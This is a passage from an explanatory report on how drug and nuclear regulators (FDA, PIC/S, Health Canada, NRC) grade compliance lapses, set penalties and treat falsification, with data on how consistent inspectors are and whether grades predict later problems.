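Because of those improvements, he refused to close the plants, but he ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had properly validated how it made them. Barr said these products accounted for about 40 percent of its sales, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*. For 15 others, Barr had to do new validation studies but could keep selling them if it retested existing batches by proper methods.

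Wolin wrote that "Reliance on faulty methods cannot be cured by subsequent compliance." If the problem is missing evidence, improving procedures today provides no evidence about the batches a company made last year. A broken pump at a reactor, by contrast, stops adding risk once somebody repairs it.

Barr is a single trial court's decision, and Wolin limited his order to one company. But the decision supports a narrower version of the argument for the rule, in which a lapse matters if it deprives the company of a good reason to believe that its drug is sound. Under that standard, some departures from what inspectors want don't matter, but a company can have a lapse that matters even when its test results look fine.

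### How the FDA grades lapses

The list of problems that an FDA inspector leaves with a company is called a Form 483. Inspectors in every EU country label each problem critical, major or other, but the FDA does not, as *A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?* explains. It grades the inspection as a whole:

- **No action indicated:** the FDA sees no need for any action.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** the inspector found problems, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
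- **Official action indicated:** the problems are serious enough for the FDA to step in.

If an inspector finds significant violations that may call for a warning letter or a formal meeting, the FDA first marks the outcome as potential official action. It reads the company's response before choosing one of the three grades. The final grade can therefore reflect what the company promised to do as well as what the inspector saw.

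In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, FDA counted 1,309 inspections of drug plants, including 61 by foreign partners. Twenty-two percent ended with no action indicated, 60 percent with voluntary action and 18 percent, or about 235, with official action. These figures are hard to reconcile with the agency's general statement that most inspected companies are "fully compliant." They are more consistent with a system in which nearly every plant has lapses and only a minority of those lapses matter much.

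The shares don't measure the whole industry's performance, because the FDA chooses plants with a risk model and also inspects in response to specific concerns. Official action followed 21.6 percent of inspections in the United States but 8 percent in China, and the difference could partly reflect which plants the inspectors visited.

#### From a letter to a prosecution

The FDA's sanctions range from public warning letters to seizures and court orders. It stops a foreign plant's shipments by issuing an import alert, which lets officials hold the products at the border without testing them. The worst cases can lead to criminal prosecution, with fines and prison. The FDA generally cannot force a company to recall a drug, although Wolin held that a court can.

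Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA official*, reported that the FDA's drug center sent 50 percent more warning letters in fiscal year 2025 than the year before and issued 126 import alerts. But only 35 percent of the letters concerned manufacturing. Much of the increase came from letters to telehealth companies that made false claims about drugs mixed by pharmacies.

Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), consultants whose slightly wider count includes biological products, found 303 letters. Of these, 135 followed an inspection, and 16 of those went to people running clinical trials. That leaves at most 119 letters based on inspections of manufacturers, roughly half the number of inspections graded "official action indicated". The comparison is rough, because a letter may go out the year after the inspection, but it suggests that even the worst of the three grades often does not lead promptly to a public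 letter.

The grade can still cost a company months of sales, because lapses in making an old drug can delay approval of a new one. The FDA reviewed nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a plant, including requests to change existing products. It held up 12 percent of them because of concerns about a plant. In more than half of those cases, the plant already had an official action grade, or a potential one, when the company applied.

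One of the most common problems behind these refusals was failing to properly investigate discrepancies or bad batches, which was also one of Barr's main faults. Another was failing to write down or follow the duties of the quality control unit, the staff who decide whether a batch can leave the plant.

### The international scale

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is an association of national drug inspectorates. Its guidance PI 040-1, which PIC/S (2019) wrote to make grades more consistent between countries, sorts individual lapses, or deficiencies, into four classes:

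| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical | The lapse has produced a harmful product or creates a significant risk of one, or the company has engaged in fraud, misrepresentation or falsification of products or data |
| Major | The product may not match what the authorities approved, the company has not put required controls into effect, or its procedures for releasing batches have failed |
| Other | Any other departure from GMP |
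| Comment | A one-off minor discrepancy, which inspectors mention but do not usually count as a deficiency |

Related lapses can also receive a higher class together than any would alone. The guidance is not binding, and inspectors can consider the plant's history.

PIC/S grades danger more severely than missing proof of safety, as its treatment of cross-contamination shows. Cross-contamination happens when traces of one drug get into the next. If poor controls have let contamination exceed the safe limit, or created a significant risk of that, the deficiency is critical. If the controls merely fail to give adequate confidence that contamination will stay below the limit, it is major. Similarly, a company that has not validated its cleaning or test methods normally has a major deficiency, even if every batch so far has passed.

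Sterile drugs are the main exception. Failing to validate sterilization, or the water or ventilation system used for sterile products, is critical. The maker of injectable drugs that never validated its new sterilizer would receive the highest grade, which makes sense because a contaminated injection can kill. For any manufacturer, having no master batch documents (the approved instructions for making a batch) or no manufacturing records is also critical. Without them, an inspector cannot tell what the company was supposed to do or what it did.

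Missing information can also lower a grade. Inspectors may class a deficiency as "other" because they don't know enough to call it major or critical. The effect seems to depend on who lacks the information. A manufacturer should be able to show that its process works, so its ignorance counts against it, while an inspector should be able to support a serious accusation. But the two cases can be hard to separate, because a company's poor records may leave both the company and the inspector without the information they need.

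#### Moving up or down one level

After choosing an initial class for a deficiency, inspectors consider whether anything about the case increases or reduces the risk. They can then move the deficiency up or down one class, provided it fits the definition of the new class.

Inspectors can give a repeated lapse a higher grade if the company did not properly correct it after an earlier inspection. The increase is not automatic, and the inspector should also find a further fault, such as a serious failure to look for the cause or an unreasonably slow correction. The TGA, Australia's drug regulator, can likewise upgrade a deficiency that a company has not fixed by the follow-up inspection.

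Product risk can raise or lower the grade. PIC/S defines a high-risk product as one that is highly susceptible to contamination during manufacture or storage.

A second safeguard can lower a grade. Suppose a plant stores its printed packaging so untidily that workers could put the wrong label on a drug. The inspector may downgrade this deficiency if a validated camera system checks the finished packages, because the camera checks every one, unlike a laboratory test of 100 tablets. A company's plan to correct the problem can also support a downgrade, but inspectors considering a downgrade from critical should also think about products that have already left the plant.

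If some factors raise the risk and others reduce it, inspectors weigh them together. The guidance does not assign weights to the factors, so two inspectors could agree on the facts and still reach different grades. PIC/S acknowledges that how an inspector writes up and groups the lapses can also affect the grade.

#### Missing cleaning records

Suppose an inspector asks a plant for the cleaning records of a mixing tank and the plant has none. PIC/S lists missing cleaning records as a major deficiency. The final grade would depend on what the plant makes in the tank and why the records are missing:

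| Case | Initial class | Adjustment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tablet, one entry missing from otherwise complete records | Comment | None | Comment |
| Low-risk tablet, no records | Major | Down one level for low product risk | Other |
| Low-risk tablet, no records, and the company ignored the same finding last time | Major | Low product risk and repetition offset each other | Major |
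| Sterile injectable, no records | Major | Up one level for high product risk | Critical |
| Either product, invented records | Critical | None | Critical |

If the plant uses the tank only for the tablet, a missed cleaning would mostly leave traces of the same product, and few microbes would grow in the dry powder. The workers may well have cleaned the tank every time, and if they didn't, the likely harm is small.

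The injectable is harder to grade. Inspectors can upgrade the deficiency to critical only if the missing records indicate a significant risk of harm. If the plant also sterilizes the tank by a validated cycle after each cleaning and has records of every cycle, the deficiency could stay major, because sterilization is a second safeguard against microbes. The case for critical would be stronger if the plant uses the tank for several drugs, because sterilization would not remove residue from the previous drug.

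Now suppose that the tablet plant does have cleaning records, but a supervisor wrote them all the night before the inspection. The tank is as clean as it was in the second row of the table, yet the grade rises two levels, from "other" to "critical", which is more than any of the ordinary adjustments allows.

### Canada's version

Canadian inspectors use a similar scale, from Risk 1 (critical) to Risk 3 (other), but Health Canada's *Risk classification guide for drug good manufacturing practices observations (GUI-0023)* (2020) differs from PI 040-1 in several ways.

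The Canadian guide provides for upgrades but describes no downgrades. Inspectors can raise any Risk 3 lapse to Risk 2, and some Risk 2 lapses to Risk 1, for example if the problem affects more than one area of the plant. They consider the product when they choose a grade, so they may show some leniency for a low-risk tablet, but the guide has no separate step for this. Failing to keep sanitation records is Risk 2, while keeping incomplete ones is Risk 3.

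Canadian inspectors also rate the plant as a whole, either compliant or non-compliant, whereas PI 040-1 sets out no such rating. A plant with only Risk 3 lapses, or with a few isolated Risk 2 lapses, is generally compliant. A single Risk 1 lapse generally makes it non-compliant, as do numerous or systemic Risk 2 lapses. A non-compliant rating can lead the regulator to suspend the plant's license or add conditions to it. The rating is easy for outsiders to understand, but a compliant plant may still have lapses to fix.

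The long list of examples in the Canadian guide gives inspectors more help than the PIC/S list, but it is not always consistent. Having no written master formula is Risk 1 in the part on manufacturing, while having no master production documents is Risk 2 in the part on records, so an inspector could reasonably give the same missing document either grade.

The Canadian scale puts the stability test that was three days late in Risk 3, its lowest class, because one of its examples for that class is failing to test stored tablets "at the time required by the written program." Having no data at all to establish a drug's shelf life is Risk 1. The American statute applies the same word, "adulterated," to both lapses.

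### Why falsification is critical

Both the PIC/S guidance and the Canadian guide put falsification in the top class, whether or not it endangered anyone. The best reason for this is that a false record damages the evidence more than a missing one does. An inspector who finds a blank page knows that the cleaning may not have happened and can ask for more tests, but has no reason to ask if someone has invented an entry. Once the false entry is discovered, the same people's other records are in doubt too, as with the reactor technician who signed for a pump test he never ran.

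Requiring inspectors to prove danger would also have a practical drawback, because a company could gain by tampering with the evidence. The same applies to aviation companies that refuse access.

Falsifications vary widely in seriousness. A worker who forgets to initial a form on Friday and backdates the initials on Monday has falsified a record, and so has a manager who invents sterility results. Putting both in the same class seems harsh, and it could tempt inspectors to describe the worker's entry as a mere error. PIC/S leaves a little room for leniency, since it lists falsification among examples that are critical "in the absence of risk reducing factors." But inspectors can downgrade a deficiency to major only if it does not meet the definition of critical, and falsified data meet that definition however harmless the drug is. In practice, leniency probably has to come later, when the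 authority chooses its response. At that stage, PIC/S tells inspectorates to consider whether the company acted with indifference or premeditation and how far it cooperated.

Health Canada is almost as strict about the plant's rating. It says falsification will generally lead to a non-compliant rating, whatever the plant makes.

#### Ranbaxy

The best-known prosecution over falsified data involved Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three over adulterated drugs and four for knowingly making material false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $350 million to settle civil claims that it had caused government health programs to pay for substandard drugs.

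The false statements concerned the dates of stability tests. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it tested stored drugs on schedule, but it had run some tests weeks or months later than it reported. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Tests run that close together cannot show how a drug changes over time, which is the purpose of a stability program.

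If Ranbaxy had reported the true dates, an inspector using today's Canadian guide might have put an isolated delay in the lowest class and a program with this many gaps in the middle class. The FDA could have asked for new tests or a shorter shelf life, but it had no reason to do either because the dates were false.

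## From grade to penalty: fault, repetition and self-correction

A false date turned Ranbaxy's late stability tests from a routine lapse into a crime. The NRC can also raise a violation's grade sharply if someone broke the rule knowingly. Whether the NRC then fines a company depends mostly on the company's record, who found the violation and how well the company fixed it.

### Fault

The NRC calls a violation willful if somebody deliberately broke a requirement or falsified information, or acted with careless disregard. A person acts with careless disregard when they are unsure whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies, and go ahead without checking, knowing they may break it. This is closer to what the FAA calls recklessness than to ordinary negligence.

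Suppose three planners at different plants each schedule the generator test three days late. One misreads the calendar, so the violation is not willful. Another suspects that the deadline is Friday, not Monday, but doesn't check, which is careless disregard. The third knows the deadline but ignores it because the test would hold up other work, so the violation is deliberate.

The revised policy that Wright attached to his vote typically puts a willful violation at level III at least, however little it affected safety. Suppose a mechanic skips a greasing step on a pump that runs well without it. The violation is minor if he forgot, but if he knew he had skipped the step and signed for it anyway, the NRC could put it at level III, the same level as a safety system being out of action for a short time. The company could then face a fine. If a violation was willful, the NRC can also make an order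 take effect immediately, before any hearing.

This is a large increase in severity for a lapse involving a small amount of grease. The best argument for it is also the argument for treating falsified drug records as critical. If the mechanic signed for one step he had skipped, his other signatures are in doubt too. The drawback is that a level III grade no longer indicates a moderate hazard. Commissioner Crowell wrote that the NRC and the industry are better served the more closely severity levels follow the significance of the underlying issue, but he kept the rule on willful violations when he marked up the draft.

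The word "typically" leaves NRC staff some discretion. They consider the person's position and the underlying problem, as they do for process violations. They also consider whether the act was deliberate or only careless, and whether anyone gained money or another advantage from it. The policy gives these factors no fixed weights.

#### The junior employee

There is one narrow way for a willful violation to escape formal enforcement. The NRC may record it without issuing a notice of violation in these circumstances:

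- The company found the violation itself and promptly told the NRC, even if no rule required a report.
- The person responsible held a low-level position.
- The person seems to have acted without management's involvement, and poor supervision did not cause the violation.
- The company responded firmly enough to show its other workers that the matter was serious.

The director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement must also approve. The requirement that the person hold a low-level position excludes first-line supervisors and anyone who personally holds a license, because the NRC generally counts them as company officials. Even a newly licensed control room operator would therefore not normally qualify.

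The exception protects an employer whose controls worked from being punished for one worker's dishonesty. It could apply to the technician who signed for a backup pump test that he never ran, if the plant's own auditors caught him the next day and the plant told the resident inspector and disciplined him. It probably could not apply if the auditors discovered two years later that he had invented 400 records, because a plant with adequate audits would have noticed sooner.

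#### Refusing to correct a minor violation

If a company willfully lets a minor violation continue by refusing to fix it within a reasonable time, the NRC should treat it as more than minor. Suppose an inspector points out that a drawing shows the wrong type of valve, and the plant's managers refuse to correct it because they have other priorities. The violation is now more serious, even though the drawing is no more dangerous than before, because the NRC lets minor violations go unpunished on the understanding that companies will correct them.

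The NRC's rule was broader in 1995, when it abolished level V. A minor violation that needed a formal response rose to at least level IV if the company failed to correct it or committed it repeatedly or willfully. The current passage covers refusal to correct a violation but does not mention repetition, so a company that repeats a minor violation and corrects it each time is in a better position than one that commits it once and refuses to correct it.

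### Adding up small lapses

Regulators disagree on whether several small lapses can be graded as one larger lapse. PIC/S lets drug inspectors report several "other" deficiencies together as a major one. The NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) bars inspectors from combining separate performance deficiencies into one of greater significance. If a single deficiency has several examples, the worst example sets the grade.

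Suppose a plant's staff leave sensitive security plans unattended ten times. If all ten lapses happen inside the plant's protected area, the finding is green, just as it would be for one. If nine happen there and the tenth happens in a hotel lobby, the tenth alone makes the finding white.

The FAA has a different problem because one mistake can break a rule hundreds of times. Suppose an airline clerk types the wrong inspection interval into a computer, and 300 flights leave with the inspection overdue. At $15,000 per flight, the midpoint of the penalty range for a careless level 2 violation by a large company, the fine would be $4.5 million. The FAA has special penalty ranges for such cases.

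#### White findings since January 2026

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to watch a reactor. Plants in column 1 get routine inspections, and plants in higher columns get progressively more attention. Previously, several white results could together move a plant from column 2 to column 3. The Commission approved ending this practice in a memorandum of January 26, 2026, and the NRC changed its rules in May.

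The Commission also approved removing white findings from the matrix if the company identified them itself, although the NRC still carries out a follow-up inspection before closing them. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, this exemption should encourage companies to look for such problems, and no longer adding findings together should bring the response to white findings into line with their significance.

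The old rule was crude because it counted white findings regardless of their size. A white finding can mean an increase in core damage frequency of anywhere from just over 1 to 10 in a million per year. If one plant has three findings of 2 in a million, they add up to 6, which is still in the white range. If another has three findings of 4 in a million, they add up to 12, which would be yellow if a single lapse had caused it. The old rule treated these two plants alike, but so does the new one, which ignores the total in both cases. Where analysts have already calculated the increases, adding them up would have been better than either rule.

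#### For and against

The best reason to consider lapses together is that they can make each other worse. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, needs only one, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. A lapse that disables one pump raises the chance of having no pump to one in 100. If separate lapses disable both pumps at once, the chance is 100 percent, about fifty times the 2 percent that adding the two increases would give.

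A regulator can account for some combined deficiencies without a rule for adding them together. When NRC security inspectors grade an unguarded opening, such as a drainage tunnel, they count the barriers and alarms that an intruder would still have to defeat. They credit only those that meet certain conditions, one of which is that an alarm must work. A broken alarm behind an open tunnel therefore counts against the plant in the tunnel's grade, even though the inspector can't add the two deficiencies together.

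This doesn't help when violations share a cause. Ten late calibrations may each be harmless but together show that nobody is running the calibration program. The NRC's cross-cutting issues program looks for shared causes, such as human error, behind findings in different areas. In the January memorandum, the Commission told the staff to sort these causes into broader categories and to reconsider how many findings count as a theme. The second instruction matters more now that inspectors write up fewer green findings, because the program has fewer findings to examine.

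However, a count of lapses depends heavily on the inspector. One may record ten wrenches overdue for calibration as ten deficiencies, while another records one faulty calibration schedule. Longer inspections also find more lapses. If the total determines the grade, a plant that inspectors examine more closely, or that records its own mistakes more honestly, may look worse than one they neglect. Some minor lapses also don't add up to a serious one, since no number of missing initials is as serious as an unvalidated sterilizer.

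It seems reasonable to combine lapses that share a cause or weaken the same protection, and to grade the rest separately. An inspector who combines lapses should have to say what connects them. The decision would still require judgment, but the company could at least dispute the connection.

#### When a violation counts as repeated

The NRC considers a violation repetitive if the company's correction of an earlier one could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. The agency normally looks back two years, or over the period between the last two inspections if that is longer. For example, a plant might test a generator late because of a scheduling error, then test it late again a year later. The second lapse would be repetitive if the same scheduling error caused it, but probably not if a storm had kept the staff away.

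### From a grade to a fine

The NRC considers a fine for any violation at level I, II or III. The starting amount depends on the severity level and on the type of company, since a reactor could do more damage than a hospital and its owner can afford to pay more. Level I carries 100 percent of the base amount for that type, level II 80 percent and level III 50 percent. With the base amounts in the August 2025 policy, the results are:

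| Who committed the violation | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Fuel plant with the more sensitive nuclear material | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
| Other fuel plants, centrifuge enrichment plants | $90,000 | $72,000 | $45,000 |
| Test reactor, industrial radiographer | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Hospital, university, research reactor | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

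The NRC sets the figure for a level I violation at a reactor by rounding the legal maximum down to the nearest $10,000. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*, the maximum for 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, so the rounding rule would now give $370,000, and the other amounts would rise in proportion. The NRC applies the amount in force when it assesses the fine, whereas the FAA applies the amount in force when the violation happened.

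#### Three questions

The NRC then follows a flow chart with three possible outcomes: no fine, the base fine for that level, or twice the base fine.

NRC staff first ask whether the case is a non-willful level III violation at a company with no escalated enforcement action in the past two years or the past two inspections, whichever is longer. If so, they skip the next question, which is who found the violation.

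In all other cases, they ask whether the company deserves credit for identifying the problem. Finally, in every case, they ask whether it corrected the problem promptly and comprehensively. For a level III violation at a power reactor, the possible results are:

| Situation | Good correction | Poor correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not willful, no recent escalated action | Nothing | $180,000 |
| Any other case, with credit for identification | Nothing | $180,000 |
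| Any other case, without credit for identification | $180,000 | $360,000 |

The operator replaced a cracked valve without reporting it. Suppose the omission was not willful and the NRC puts it at level III.

In one version, the company has had no escalated action for five years. When an NRC inspector asks about the valve, the company sends the missing report, searches its maintenance records for other defects it should have reported, and changes the procedure that led its engineers to think no report was necessary. It receives a notice of violation but no fine.

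In another version, the company had an escalated action last year. The inspector learns about the valve from an ordinary maintenance log that the company's auditors had already read, so the company gets no credit for identification. It sends the missing report but doesn't look for others until the NRC tells it to, so it gets no credit for correction either. The fine is $360,000, although the violation and its grade are the same in both versions.

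Correction matters most in the flow chart. A company with a clean record can avoid a fine through good correction alone. If its correction is poor, a company is always fined at least the base amount, even if it gets credit for identifying the violation.

The fine for one violation at a power reactor can't exceed the legal daily maximum of $372,240, so the NRC can double the $180,000 fine for level III but not the $288,000 for level II or the $360,000 for level I. At level I, a company that neither found nor fixed the problem would therefore pay only $12,240 more than one that found it but fixed it badly. To fine a company much more for a grave violation, the NRC has to count several violations or several days.

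#### Who found it, and how well they fixed it

A company normally gets credit for identification if it finds a problem before the problem causes an event, even if it missed earlier chances to find it. Under Wright's text, a discovery by the company's contractor or an outside auditor it hired also counts, and the company need not have realized that the problem was a violation.

If an event such as a flooded floor revealed the problem, the NRC considers how easy the problem was to discover, whether the company was looking for it at the time, and how hard the company worked to find the cause. The company normally gets credit when a pump fails during a routine test, since the test is meant to find such failures. If an NRC inspector found the problem, the company can still get credit if it could not reasonably have found the problem earlier. The company must present the evidence for leniency,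 because the NRC will not search for it.

The Commission will need similar distinctions for white findings, now that those a company identifies itself no longer count in the Action Matrix. It has told the staff to define these distinctions clearly. The definition could matter more to a plant than the fine, since it may determine whether the plant faces additional inspections.

A correction must restore safety promptly and then prevent similar violations. The NRC considers whether the company analyzed the cause properly, whether it checked its other sites, and whether the agency had to push it to act. Before the 2026 revision, if the NRC found the problem and the company got no credit for identifying it, the period for judging the correction started when the NRC gave notice. It now normally starts when the company first became aware of the problem, so a company can't ignore a known fault until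 an inspector raises it and then claim to have acted quickly.

A reasonable objection to this credit is that a company could in principle commit one serious violation after another and pay nothing, as long as it found and fixed each one. But fining every company the full amount for its violation's grade would punish those that look hardest for violations. The NRC therefore keeps some discretion over penalties.

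#### Discretion

NRC managers can raise or lower the flow chart's result to fit the case, and can impose a fine even where the chart gives none. They can also fine a company for each day of a violation graded level III or more serious, if the company knew about the violation and had a clear chance to correct it but did not. In deciding whether to fine by the day, they consider the actual harm, how far management was to blame, whether earlier corrections had failed, and how long the violation lasted.

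Some adjustments are meant to stop companies from profiting from violations. If a company deliberately works without an NRC license to avoid the fees, the NRC can fine it up to about three times the base amount. The NRC also sets special fines for losing or dumping radioactive material, based on roughly three times the average cost of legal disposal, because a level III fine of $9,000 might otherwise cost less than proper disposal.

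Companies can also ask for mediation instead of waiting for a decision. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), one reason the agency agrees to mediate is to get a more comprehensive correction than it would expect from ordinary enforcement.

### Non-cited violations

The NRC doesn't use the flow chart for most violations. It normally closes a level IV violation, or one linked to a green finding, as a non-cited violation. It describes the violation in an inspection report but sends no notice and imposes no fine, and the company needs to reply only if it wants to dispute the facts.

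A company with a corrective action program that the NRC has inspected and accepted qualifies fairly easily. It must enter the violation in the program, which tracks problems until they are fixed, and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be willful, apart from the exception for junior employees. A level IV violation also fails to qualify if poor correction of an earlier violation let it recur and the NRC found the recurrence.

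A company without an accepted program must also have found the violation itself. Suppose NRC inspectors discover the same level IV record-keeping lapse at a reactor and at a small radiography firm. The reactor operator has an accepted program, so it enters the lapse there and hears no more about it. The radiography firm has no such program, so it normally gets a notice of violation and has to explain itself in writing. The NRC treats the two differently, though this looks unfair to the smaller firm, because it has a reason to believe that the reactor operator will correct the lapse and no such reason for the firm.

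Even the more serious findings at reactors rarely lead to fines. The NRC doesn't normally consider a fine for a violation that it ranks by color unless the violation had actual consequences, such as an overexposure or a release of radioactive material above the limits. A broken safety pump can be rated yellow but lead to no fine if nobody needed it. The NRC relies instead on extra inspections, which take up the plant's time and attention. The January 2026 changes are therefore more important than they look, because they reduced the extra oversight that takes the place of a fine.

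### How often the NRC uses its heavier tools

The NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025, slightly more than its five-year average, according to Morgan Lewis, which cites the agency's annual enforcement report. The count covers notices for violations at level III or above, notices for findings that are white or worse, fines and certain orders. It includes actions against individuals and unlicensed companies as well as license holders. The NRC's 156 security inspections at power plants that year produced 59 findings of very low significance and only two escalated actions.

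Most escalated actions in 2024 did not carry a fine. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for that year lists 14 notices with proposed fines, about a fifth of the 73 escalated actions. The proposed fines totaled $188,000, an average of about $13,400, which is in the range for hospitals and radiographers. A single level III fine at a power reactor would have made up nearly all of that total, so the NRC probably did not propose any at the standard rate.

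The sums are small for a reactor owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so it would earn the whole year's fines in under five hours and the $360,000 for the unreported valve in about nine. If the NRC's penalties influence how reactor operators behave, the public notice and follow-up inspections probably matter more than the money.

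## Whether inspectors agree and whether grades predict trouble

The NRC's public notices and follow-up inspections depend on the grade, so a grade needs to be more than one inspector's opinion. Ideally, different inspectors would give the same lapse the same grade, and plants with worse grades would later have more trouble. Inspectors could agree perfectly on grades that predict nothing, but if they disagree widely, a grade depends mostly on the inspector and can't predict much about the plant.

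### Four NRC regions

Some of the NRC's four regional offices recorded far more violations than others, and until 2013 nobody had explained why. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared about 12,000 findings and violations at reactors from 2000 through 2012. About 98 percent were low-grade (green or severity level IV). The rest were escalated (white or worse, or severity levels I to III).

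| NRC region | Reactors | Low-grade findings per reactor | Low-grade findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Escalated findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

A reactor in the West had 2.7 times as many low-grade findings as one in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested several reasons unrelated to the inspectors' judgment, and GAO checked the ones it could.

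Inspectors spent somewhat more time at each Western reactor, but they also recorded 2.3 times as many low-grade findings per hour as inspectors in the Southeast. (GAO reported a ratio of more than 3.5, but it divided the hourly rate by the number of reactors, which exaggerates the gap because the West has fewer of them.) Neither extra scrutiny of troubled plants nor reactor age explained the difference. The Southeast had more reactors under increased oversight than the West in 36 of the 48 quarters GAO examined, and the Western reactors were on average five years younger.

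Ownership fitted the regional differences in findings better. Companies that run several plants can apply the lessons from one to the others. Such companies ran 94 percent of the reactors in the Southeast but only 24 percent in the West. However, they also ran a larger share in the Midwest than in the Northeast, and the Midwest still had more findings per reactor. GAO could not test whether Western plants were worse maintained, because the NRC had no readily available data on maintenance quality.

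The remaining possible explanation is that inspectors applied the rules differently. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued low-grade findings more aggressively than the others. Some managers also interpreted the "more than minor" threshold differently, and regions could write up the same problem as one finding or several. GAO could not determine how much each of these differences mattered and recommended that the NRC find out.

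The NRC then gave staff from headquarters and all four regions an exercise in identifying and grading performance deficiencies. This is a better test than comparing counts, because differences between plants can't affect the result. According to GAO, the NRC's December 2014 analysis confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. In a 2015 blog post, *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight*, the NRC admitted that its annual self-assessments had concentrated on significant issues, so disagreements about the lowest grades had lasted longer than they might have.

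Escalated findings were more uniform, at about two per reactor in three of the four regions. NRC officials attributed this uniformity to headquarters' extra review of these findings. GAO noted that the fourth region, the Midwest, had nearly twice as many because it issued more than three times as many level III violations.

When grades are based on added risk, similar lapses can receive different grades without inconsistency. NRC officials described two plants where similar problems had disabled the same kind of backup water pump. One finding was green and the other white, because the plants differed in how much they depended on the pump.

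The regional gap in green findings was widest in 2013, according to King, and narrowed after the 2015 training. But the problem continued to appear in surveys and evaluations until 2023.

### Cybersecurity findings

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found similar disagreements in inspections of how reactors protect their digital systems against attack. The NRC has done these inspections routinely since 2022, and by September 2025 inspectors had identified 339 performance deficiencies. Plants base their defenses on industry or NRC guides that list 147 security controls but don't explain in detail how far a plant must go with each or how to judge whether it works. Some companies complained that inspectors filled the gap with their own interpretations. The auditors watched one inspection, where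 the inspectors and the company disagreed about how to evaluate particular controls.

The NRC tries to make its grades more consistent by holding a meeting after every cybersecurity inspection with staff from headquarters and the other regions. The inspecting region may then change a finding's severity or drop the finding. The meeting is a sensible precaution, but the inspection procedure doesn't explain how it can affect findings, so a company may not understand why its grade changed.

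Inspectors also told the auditors that they wanted more examples of how colleagues had judged particular controls. The NRC was instead about to retire its collection of examples, which the auditors warned could lead to more or longer discussions at the meetings. The audit is weaker evidence of inconsistency than GAO's counts, because it relies heavily on what companies and inspectors said. But it suggests that inconsistency returns whenever inspectors have to apply a broad requirement to something new.

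### Strict and lenient drug investigators

Individual inspectors differ, as regions do. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft of their 2011 study, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analyzed 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 drug plants between 1990 and 2003. They asked whether which investigator carried out an inspection affected the chance of "official action indicated", the FDA's worst grade. To separate the investigator's effect from the plant's, they allowed for the kinds of drugs the plant made, its previous grade, the reason for the inspection and many other differences.

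Some investigators were 30 percent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20 percent less likely. If the median investigator imposed sanctions after 20 of 100 comparable inspections, a strict one would impose them after 26 and a lenient one after 16. Macher and colleagues note that Feinstein had found substantial differences among individual NRC inspectors as early as 1989.

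These differences don't necessarily mean that investigators would grade the same lapse differently. Investigators' training and recent experience also affected the results, so some may have noticed problems that others missed. For example, an investigator who has taken a course on sterilization might spot a flaw in a sterilizer's validation that a colleague would miss. The colleague would need that training, rather than clearer grading rules, to find the flaw.

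### Inspections and later recalls

There is fairly good evidence that the overall result of an inspection predicts later trouble, at least for medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed device plants over seven years and found that worse inspection results reliably predicted more recalls. It used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate of an event over time, in a form that allows for several recalls at the same plant.

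However, the prediction became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a particular plant. The rate of later recalls also rose with that experience, whatever result the investigator gave. Compared with the rate after an investigator's first visit, it was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third. The 57 percent figure is shaky because the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits.

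This may be because a returning investigator looks mainly where the problems were last time, and the plant, expecting this, fixes mainly those. Or the FDA may send the same investigator back to plants that are already difficult. Ball and colleagues favored the view that familiarity weakens inspections, and proposed rotating investigators between plants.

If familiarity has the same effect at reactors, it matters for the NRC's recent reforms. The staff wanted resident inspectors, who are at the plant every day, to take over from the team that inspects corrective action programs. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued for keeping a team of inspectors from elsewhere because they would be more objective. The device study gives his position some support, although a resident inspector also sees far more of a plant than an occasional visitor does.

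#### Grades that prevent what they predict

A bad grade can also change what happens next, which makes its predictive value hard to measure. An earlier GAO report found that drug plants tended to develop shortages soon after receiving the FDA's worst grade, perhaps because the required corrections interrupted production. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (2025) tested this with an instrumental variable analysis, which uses differences in grades that arise for reasons unrelated to a plant's risk of shortages, so that plants already in trouble don't distort the comparison. It found instead that the worst grade reduced the risk of later shortages, and that more severe grades generally reduced it more.

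If plants with severe grades later do no worse than others, the grades may have been uninformative, or they may have prompted the plants to fix their problems. Low-severity grades are less likely to prompt fixes, because a company that receives one usually has to do much less in response.

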